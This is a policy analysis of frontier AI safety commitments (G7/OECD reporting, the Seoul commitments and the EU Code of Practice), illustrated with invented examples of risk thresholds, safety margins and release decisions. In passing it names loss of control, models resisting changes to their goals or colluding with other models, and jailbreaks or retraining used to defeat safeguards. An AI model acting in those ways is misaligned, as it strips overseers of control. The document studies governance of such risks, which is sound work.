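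Even two detailed answers can be hard to compare. In response to a question about outside experts, Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that some external groups tested Gemini 1.5 full-time while others spent one or two days a week on it, but it doesn't name the groups. OpenAI names several of its testers but doesn't say how much time each of them had. We would need to know both who the testers were and how much time they had to judge either company's external testing.

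### How much unverified answers are worth

A company can write a reassuring answer with little effort. Suppose half of all companies have strong security, and 95% of them report strict limits on access to their model weights, as do 80% of companies with weak security. A good answer then raises the probability that a company has strong security only from 50% to 54%. These numbers are invented, but few companies with weak security are likely to admit it on a public website.

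A missing answer would be more informative. With the same numbers, a company that reports no such limits has an 80% chance of weak security. The White House commitments let companies say nothing about weight security, whereas the OECD requires them to answer a direct question about it. However, a reference to another page counts as an answer, so a company can avoid the question without leaving it blank.

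The questionnaire may already have led companies to disclose some new information. Wang and colleagues, who used documents from before the end of 2024, gave neither OpenAI nor Google the point for an insider-threat programme. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a dedicated insider-threat team that monitors for anomalous activity, and Google also mentioned a dedicated team. Both companies could have published this for other reasons, but the statements are now public and specific enough for a former employee to contradict them if they are false, which makes them much easier to disprove than a vague promise to take security seriously.

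Public answers could also put pressure on companies if customers, journalists or investors compared them and favoured the companies with better ones. The OECD (2026) describes the information in the reports as "comparable", but in its summary of the first round it says comparability "is sometimes limited". The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make the answers easier to compare, but somewhat less detailed. For example, a company that gives outside red-teamers two days with a model can tick the same box as one that gives them six months.

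According to the OECD's summary, participants strongly object to anyone ranking the reports, because this could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. Their objection is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the answers, since a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that hid it. But a company has little to fear from comparison if everyone treats its report as a good-faith contribution. For now, there is better evidence that reporting helps companies internally. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams, though this too is self-reported.

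Verification would make ranking fairer, even if it covered only some claims. For example, OpenAI reported that an independent auditor reviews its security measures at least once a year. The OECD's rules already allow it to request non-public supporting information, so it could ask for the auditor's letter and publish only whether the letter supported OpenAI's claim.

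## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Unlike the G7 code, they require each company to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to proceed with a model whose risk it can't keep below that level. The 16 companies that signed in May promised to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

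The commitments cover general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the text AGORA reproduces. Like the G7 code, they also apply to models that only a company's own staff use. Because the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, an older model can fall out of scope without becoming less dangerous.

### Setting a threshold and acting on it

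The text has eight commitments, numbered I to VIII, grouped under three outcomes. Five belong to the first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks.

Under commitment I, companies must assess a model's risks across its life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Companies should also consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments, as appropriate.

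Under Commitment II, companies set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They can base these on the model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Companies then have to check whether each model has done so and monitor how close it is. They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Unlike the White House and G7 codes, the Seoul text doesn't list the dangers that companies should consider, so a framework with no threshold for biological weapons could still fit the wording.

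Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. These mitigations include changing a model's behaviour and protecting unreleased weights.

Under Commitment IV, companies set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, including a process for continuing to develop and deploy it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. A company may therefore release a model with a dangerous capability if it judges that its safeguards are good enough. If no mitigation is good enough, companies commit not to develop or release the model, so a developer should stop training even if the model is unfinished.

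Commitment V requires companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to check whether their mitigations still work.

### Accountability, transparency and outsiders

The second outcome, accountability, contains only commitment VI. Companies must assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to meet the first five commitments, and keep reviewing their internal governance, but they don't have to give anyone the power to overrule a chief executive who wants to launch a system.

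The third outcome is transparency. Commitment VII requires companies to be open about how they implement commitments I to VI, with the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets described in the first section. Commitment VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks, judge whether the framework is adequate and check that the company follows it. A company can comply by stating that no outsider does any of these things, though readers would then at least know that they were relying on the company's word.

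The eight commitments don't specifically require companies to monitor customers for misuse or to report incidents. Companies commit to assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle", which presumably includes the period after release, but the text doesn't specify what they should look for or whom they should tell.

The preamble also lists eight existing good practices that the signatories promise to implement. These follow the eight White House commitments in order, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges. The list mattered most for the seven original signatories that had never accepted the White House commitments: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. It is much less detailed than the White House version. For example, the list replaces the five areas that the White House wanted red-teamers to examine with "severe and novel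 threats".

### What was new

In October 2023, the UK government had already recommended in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safety frameworks that year, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The Seoul commitments drew inspiration from all three companies' frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation.

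At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East turned this advice into a shared public promise. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed even though China's government did not sign the summit's main declaration.

The promise is unusual because each company writes the rule that will bind it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the clause on not proceeding as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. This holds only if the company sets a strict threshold and does not change it. The preamble lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change and give reasons. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of safety frameworks, lists eight new versions of Anthropic's framework since the Seoul summit.

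Companies may have good reason to revise their thresholds, since one written in 2024 may make little sense for a model built in 2026. Publishing thresholds makes it harder to relax them quietly, because outsiders can compare versions and ask, for example, why a company raised its threshold a week after an alarming test.

### One test result, two thresholds

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each want to know whether their new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Each runs the same trial, in which 200 people with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless procedure about as difficult as a step in making such a weapon. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the company's model. In both trials, 10 of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 with it.

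Alder's framework defines the risk as intolerable if a model more than doubles the success rate of untrained people. Its threshold is therefore 20 successes, and the model has crossed it. Alder adds filters and repeats the trial, but some participants get around the filters and 22 still succeed, so Alder can't release the model.

Birch's framework defines the risk as intolerable if more than half of untrained people succeed with the model's help. With Birch's model, far fewer than half succeed, so Birch releases it without any filters. Both companies have kept commitment IV.

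Both thresholds are defensible, because Alder measures how much difference the model makes and Birch measures how likely an attempt is to work. But they allow very different amounts of harm. If 40 untrained people attempted the real procedure in a year and succeeded at the same rates, we would expect 4 successes without a model and 10 with one. Alder's threshold would allow up to 8 successes and Birch's up to 20.

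Alder's caution also achieves little once Birch's model is on sale, because anyone who wants this kind of help can get it from Birch. Meanwhile, Alder loses customers, which gives it a reason to raise its threshold. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI governance researcher, anticipated such a problem when the companies signed. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he argued that thresholds need to be "interoperable" so that they protect everyone.

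Chance also affects the results, so with only 100 people in each group, Alder could repeat its second trial and get 19 successes instead of 22. The Seoul text requires companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, but it has no rule for borderline results. Alder could keep repeating the trial until the model passed, unless its own framework ruled that out.

### Who signed and who published a framework

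The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government last added names to its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing frameworks.

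METR, one of the labs that tested OpenAI's o1, also keeps track of who has published. Its lists give the following picture:

| When the company first published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Around the Paris summit in February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only) |
| By the end of March 2025 | Nvidia |
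| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices but did not produce a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025) checked the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled all of it. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, the same as the number of original signatories without a qualifying framework on METR's list. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The grades reflect the group's own judgement, but it found vague thresholds even at companies that had published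 on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 published frameworks in March 2025, and there were still 12 in December. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight companies without a framework. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments.

Twelve of 20 is also the best available figure for late 2026, but part of it dates from METR's count in December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, covered seven of the signatories and found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The other six companies without one in METR's count may have published one since. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has also signed the EU code, which requires a framework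 but doesn't always require the company to publish even a summary.

### The objection that companies mark their own work

Under the Seoul commitments, a company can set its own risk threshold, design and run the test, and judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Nobody outside Birch would know if it had chosen its threshold because it expected its model to pass.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. The research organisation SaferAI examined 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. Evidence that a framework is in use can also come from the company that wrote it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on Anthropic's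 answer to a survey.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary commitments when the companies signed. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not provided the agreed access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

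One remedy is for a company to pay an outsider to check whether it follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission them. These reviews could catch a company that ignored its own threshold. They would not help if the threshold was too lenient, as in Birch's case, because the reviewer would have to report that Birch had done what it promised.

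The best defence of letting companies set their own thresholds is that nobody was in a position to set common ones in May 2024. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU discussed thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they set themselves only "the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, civil society and academics before the Paris summit. A government that had picked a threshold anyway might have blocked harmless models or officially approved dangerous ones. When companies set their own, they could try different approaches and governments could see which worked. Companies also had the models and test results, which governments mostly lacked.

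This was a good reason to let companies write the first thresholds, but a weaker reason to let them keep doing so. The Paris summit did not produce common thresholds, and even the EU code leaves companies to define their own. Without setting a number themselves, governments could also have required every company to run the same trial and publish the result in the same form. Alder and Birch would still have had different thresholds, but everyone would have known that both models raised the success rate from 10% to 25%, and a regulator could have asked Birch why it found that acceptable.

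Some supporters of the commitments did not expect them to be sufficient. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them in the government's announcement but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped they would speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. So far they have been more useful for judging companies, because anyone can see which companies failed to publish and read what the others promised.

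### What has happened to the promise not to proceed

Companies have held models back while they worked on safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks for them. According to the Future of Life Institute, this was one case where developers judged a model too consequential to release without robust restrictions. That June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. This is how commitment IV is supposed to work when mitigations are available, although Anthropic might have done the same without signing the commitments.

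The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally in the extreme case, where no mitigation is good enough. It also found that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The Seoul text has no exception based on what competitors do. One clause lets signatories change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise not to proceed in paragraph IV. But the clause ties such changes to "the evolving state of the science", so a rival's product launch would not justify one. If the clause covered any change at all, a signatory could cancel the strongest promise in the text just by announcing a change.

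A company has a better argument if its threshold takes competitors' models into account. The text allows thresholds that use "other relevant risk factors", so Alder could count only the risk that its model adds to the risk from models already on sale. Once Birch has released its model, Alder's adds very little, so Alder can release it too. This fits the wording, but it lets the least cautious company set the threshold for everyone.

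The companies have a reasonable argument against stopping alone. If one company stops and another doesn't, the public is hardly any safer, and the more careful company loses money and influence. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. Their proposals also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, although each company had promised at Seoul to specify by February 2025 what would make it stop.

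## The EU Code of Practice: assessing risk before release

Like the Seoul commitments, the EU code lets each company decide how much risk from a model it will accept. But it also sets out the steps for making that decision and requires the company to justify it to a regulator. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, as Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

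The code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its Commitments 1 to 5 cover the steps from writing a framework to deciding whether to release a model, and 6 to 10 cover security, reporting and responsibilities inside the company.

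### A voluntary code beside a binding law

The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so signing mainly changes how the European Commission checks them. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer that hasn't signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

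Following the code is evidence that a company has complied with the Act, but not conclusive evidence. If a signatory carried out every measure, found nothing alarming and released a model that then helped a gang shut down a power grid, the Commission could still conclude that the company had failed to assess the risk as the Act requires. A signatory that skips a measure has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost the easiest way to show that it complied.

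The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. Signatories can withdraw at any time, for example if they find a revision too demanding, but the Act would still apply to them.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

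In practice, the safety chapter matters for far fewer companies than the list suggests, because few developers build models with systemic risk. The others can choose to sign it, but the list doesn't show which of them did.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties" and wrote that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). He objected to the code as a whole, not specifically to its safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia are not on the list of signatories either.

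Kaplan has a point about the level of detail. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but only the code specifies that they should forecast when they will reach their next risk tier. However, a company that dislikes a measure can prove compliance another way, so the code can't extend the law by itself. Meta's more practical difficulty is that it might have to explain in a gap analysis why it has no such forecast and what it does instead.

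### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It gained all three powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can examine a model's source code when evaluating it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In serious cases it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Hill gives a later enforcement date, August 2027, for models already on sale when the duties took effect.

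The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% is only €3 million.

The Commission's "first tool of choice" is a technical discussion with the company about whether its practices are good enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Its formal powers, including fines, are for cases where such discussions don't suffice.

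The AI Office nevertheless used one of those powers within weeks, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal discussions. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, which makes these answers more credible than the unverified ones that companies give the OECD.

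In October the Commission was still reviewing replies to its requests, including some from Chinese companies. It had not named the recipients, and the requests did not mean that any of them had broken the law, as Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Writing the framework

Commitment 1 requires a company to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The framework must define and justify the company's systemic risk tiers, which are the EU code's version of risk thresholds, and describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It must also cover who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

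The forecast is the most unusual part. For each risk that has tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. If Sieve's developer expects to reach a new tier in about nine months, and the safeguards for that tier take a year to build, it can see from the forecast that it needs to start building them now or delay the model.

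The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The review covers whether the company has followed its own rules, including any lapses and the reasons for them. Under the Seoul commitments, outsiders often have to guess from published documents whether a company has followed its rules.

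Companies also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. At a minimum, they must do the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking it safe. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, the code still requires the lighter tests but sets no date for a full assessment. That is a weakness, because a model like Sieve could do a lot of damage on its developer's own network.

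### Identifying the risks

Under Commitment 2, a company works out which systemic risks its model could create. It must always include four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for example if a model makes it much easier to design or obtain a weapon;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
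- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A Seoul signatory could leave any of these out of its framework, but an EU signatory can't.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's text range from major accidents to concentration of power. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Bad tax advice from a chatbot to one customer wouldn't be a systemic risk.

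Besides a model's capabilities, the code lists risks from its tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models, and from its circumstances, such as how many people use it and how easily they can remove its safeguards. With the same capabilities, Sieve would be more dangerous as a free download than as a service for 50 vetted security firms.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. One for Sieve might involve a gang of three programmers who use it to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals share, write a working attack and demand a ransom from all of them in the same week. Based on this scenario, testers would measure whether Sieve can find flaws in that kind of software and whether it can turn a flaw into an attack for people with the gang's level of skill. The code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be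 "appropriate".

The EU code defines "appropriate", so the word is less of a loophole than in the earlier codes. An appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company that wrote a single vague scenario for cyber offence would have trouble showing that the scenario met this definition.

### From test scores to an estimate of harm

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The company starts with information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research papers, past incidents and the capabilities of rival products. It uses this information to design model evaluations. These must include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

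The company also has to model how a capability could lead to damage, because a test score alone is not an estimate of harm. Suppose 200 criminal gangs try to use Sieve in a year, and account checks stop 180 of them. Half of the remaining 20 develop a working attack, and four of those ten attacks hit victims who haven't yet repaired the flaw. If each of those four costs the victims €5 million, the expected damage is €20 million a year.

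These numbers are invented, and a real company would be very unsure of most of them. But the exercise shows where a safeguard would help most, which a test score alone couldn't do. If better account checks let only 10 gangs through, the expected damage would fall to €10 million.

The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but not numerically. A company may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or place it in a table that combines likelihood with impact. This is reasonable for risks such as loss of control, where a precise percentage would be mostly guesswork. Unfortunately, it also lets a company call a risk "moderate" without saying how many attacks a year it means by that.

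The analysis continues after release, when the company monitors how the model behaves and how people use it.

### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in the full assessment to be accurate within the test setting, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and repeatable by others. To meet the first requirement, the company might run a test many times and keep the answers out of the training data.

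Testers have to match the skill of likely misusers at drawing out a model's capabilities, so the scenario determines how hard the testers must try. If the scenario involves three programmers with ordinary tools, the testers must get at least as much out of Sieve as those three would. If it involves a foreign intelligence service, they need far more skill and computing power. A company could therefore make its tests easier by considering only scenarios with amateurs.

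The test must also match how customers will use the model. If the developer plans to sell Sieve with tools for running code, it must test Sieve with those tools. Where appropriate, testers should also get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal might otherwise look like a lack of ability.

Evaluators also need enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed much less would need to explain why.

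Testers must also try to defeat the safeguards, for instance with jailbreaks or by retraining the model to ignore them. The more a company relies on a safeguard in judging a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must evaluate the model. This duty is stronger than those in the White House or G7 texts because it comes with requirements on access, time and resources. A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk, which should make a release harder to justify.

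It isn't always clear which evaluators are independent, because most need income and developers are their obvious customers. An evaluator with one large client would probably hesitate to call that client's model dangerous. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office described its views as provisional when it published its workshop report that October.

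### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires the company to make a decision based on its risk analysis. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also explain how it uses these tiers and criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk.

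When the company compares a test score with a tier, it has to add a safety margin for possible errors in the assessment and for changes after it. The code mentions tests that fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and safeguards that attackers get around.

Suppose Sieve's developer tests it on 100 simulated company networks. Under the developer's framework, a model reaches the cyber offence tier if it can break into at least 50% of them without human help. Sieve breaks into 38, which seems well below the tier.

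The developer then looks at its last three models. Within six months of each release, outsiders with better tools had scored up to 15 points higher than its own testers. To allow for weak elicitation, the developer adds 15 points to Sieve's score and gets 53%. It must treat the tier as reached, even though no tester has seen Sieve break into more than 38 networks.

A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier, but it needs the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier and must determine whether the risk is acceptable with them in place. If 50% was the developer's highest tier, it must also define a higher one, because the code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This ensures that the company still has a further threshold to check against as its models become dangerous.

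Commitment 5 requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks and suit the way the company releases the model. Filters on the company's own servers, for instance, would do little to protect a model that people can download. The commitment's examples include filters, refusal training, limited access and removing dangerous material from the training data, but the company doesn't have to use any particular one.

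Adding filters won't lower Sieve's 53%, since its underlying ability is the same as before. Filters only change how much of that ability reaches an attacker, so the developer needs a separate criterion for models above the tier. Say its framework accepts the risk if attackers could use the released version to break into no more than 20 of the 100 networks. The decision might then go as follows:

| Round | Safeguards | Networks that red-teamers break into | With a 15-point margin | Decision |
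|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training and filters, open to all customers | 9 | 24 | Don't release |
| 2 | The same, but only for vetted security firms | 2 | 17 | Release to those firms |

The margin in this table covers new jailbreaks that attackers might find after release. Red-teamers can open an ordinary account in the first round, but in the second they have to steal or fake a vetted firm's account, which is harder. Between the rounds, the developer has to identify and analyse the risks again, because a safeguard can create a new problem. For example, thieves could use a list of vetted firms to choose which accounts to steal.

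If no safeguard had brought the result down to 20, the developer could not have released Sieve. The rule covers further development and use as well as sale, so the developer might also have had to stop training the model or take it off its own network. If Sieve were already on the market, the developer would have to restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. The developer must also act before the limit is reached if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, for example because of an upgrade planned for the following month.

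This is stricter than the promise companies made at Seoul, mainly because of the margin. A Seoul signatory with the same test and threshold could have accepted the 38% without adding a margin and released Sieve without new safeguards.

### The lighter route for similar models

Companies often release smaller or slightly changed versions of models they have already assessed. Repeating the full assessment each time would waste skilled testers' effort, so Appendix 2 allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

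The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have passed the full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know the model as well as it would know one of its own, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the company must be unable to foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except for negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no other known difference between the two models may make the new one materially more dangerous.

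For example, Sieve's developer builds Sieve Mini, a cheaper version that breaks into 31 networks instead of 38. If it sells Mini to the same vetted firms with the same filters, Mini probably qualifies, and the developer can skip the external evaluators. If it lets anyone download Mini, the lower score is not enough to qualify, because vetting and filters kept Sieve's risk acceptable and Mini would have neither.

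The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A new version might be no better at breaking into networks but much more persuasive. The company could then be exempt from using external evaluators for cyber offence but still need them for harmful manipulation.

The code is generous in letting models from before July 2025 serve as references without having passed its full assessment. This makes little difference to the most capable new models, because few of them will score below a model that old. Gradual increases would worry me more if companies could chain them together, and the code doesn't settle whether they can.

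If each new version could become the reference for the next, ten "minor" increases of one percentage point each would take a model from 38% to 48% without any external evaluation.

### Who judges the tiers and margins

The company still chooses the tier, the test and the margin. In Sieve's case, the model reaches the tier only if the margin is at least 12 points. A developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could argue, without falsifying anything, that its testers had improved and that a margin of 10 points was enough.

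Martino Lena, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), argues that the code asks companies to justify such criteria but leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She also points out that some choices that look like technical details are judgements about which mistakes to prefer. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This risks overstating the model's abilities, whereas counting refusals as failures risks missing a dangerous one.

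How the developer counts refusals could also decide Sieve's case. Suppose 20 of its 62 failures were refusals. If the developer counts them as failures, Sieve scores 38%. If it leaves them out, Sieve scores 38 out of 80, or about 48%. If it counts them as successes, as OpenAI did, Sieve scores 58%, which is above the tier even before the developer adds any margin. Testing a version without refusal training would largely resolve how to count refusals, but better tests can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

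The duty to justify these choices still improves considerably on Seoul. Birch, the invented company with the lenient threshold for biological weapons, was supposed to explain its threshold under Seoul too, but nobody had the power to reject the explanation. As an EU signatory, Birch would have to give the AI Office its full framework and a detailed justification for each release, including the margin and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. The Office could compare Birch's framework with Alder's, test Birch's model itself and order further safeguards. An employee who knew that managers had chosen the margin to keep the model below the tier could report them through the Office's whistleblower tool, which the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

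The code's timing rules are a weak point. A company's first framework is due only two weeks before the model goes on the market, when the company may already have seen the test results. The code also doesn't clearly require the company to set the margin before the test. Later changes to the framework are harder to hide, because the company must include a note with each one explaining what changed and why.

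The AI Office also has no numerical threshold it can cite to reject a tier as too lenient. It would have to argue that the tier was not "appropriate" as the code defines the word, and the company could respond with its own experts. As far as is publicly known, the Office has so far only held discussions and requested information. Until it decides that a particular tier or margin is too lenient, companies will have to guess where the limit lies.

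Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards, because she thinks the technology changes too quickly. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the stages at which companies have to make judgements about risk, and that each company record its choices and reasons against that list. The Office could then compare companies and find lenient choices more easily, though it would still have to be willing to challenge them.

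A smaller change that would help with margins is for each company to report the margin at which its decision would have been different, which is 12 points for Sieve. If a company had used 11 points, the AI Office would know to ask about that choice first.

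## The EU Code of Practice: security, misuse monitoring and reporting

A decision to release a model depends on safeguards that can fail later. Sieve's developer judged the risk acceptable because red-teamers broke into only 2 of 100 networks when the model had filters and access was limited to vetted firms. A thief who copied the weights would avoid both safeguards and could break into at least 38. The rest of the EU code's safety chapter therefore says companies must protect the model, watch for misuse after release, report serious incidents and decide who is responsible for each task.

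These duties are demanding, and the experts who led the drafting meant them for few companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected only about 5 to 15 developers to have models with systemic risk.

### Which attackers a company must keep out

Under Commitment 6, a company must first write a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon.

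The European Commission's text describes the non-state outsiders as about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

A million euros would pay ten people for six months at €200,000 a year each, so the description fits a well-organised criminal gang. The company could also test its security against this description by hiring ten professional testers for four months and seeing whether they reach the weights.

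An intelligence service could spend a hundred times as much. The code doesn't mention states, so a company has to defend against them only if it expects them to attack. The developer of a model that finds unknown flaws in major operating systems clearly should expect such attacks. But the company makes that judgement first, and defences against gangs are much cheaper than defences against governments. The AI Office, which receives the Security Goal in the model report, could ask why a company left states out.

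### Protecting the weights

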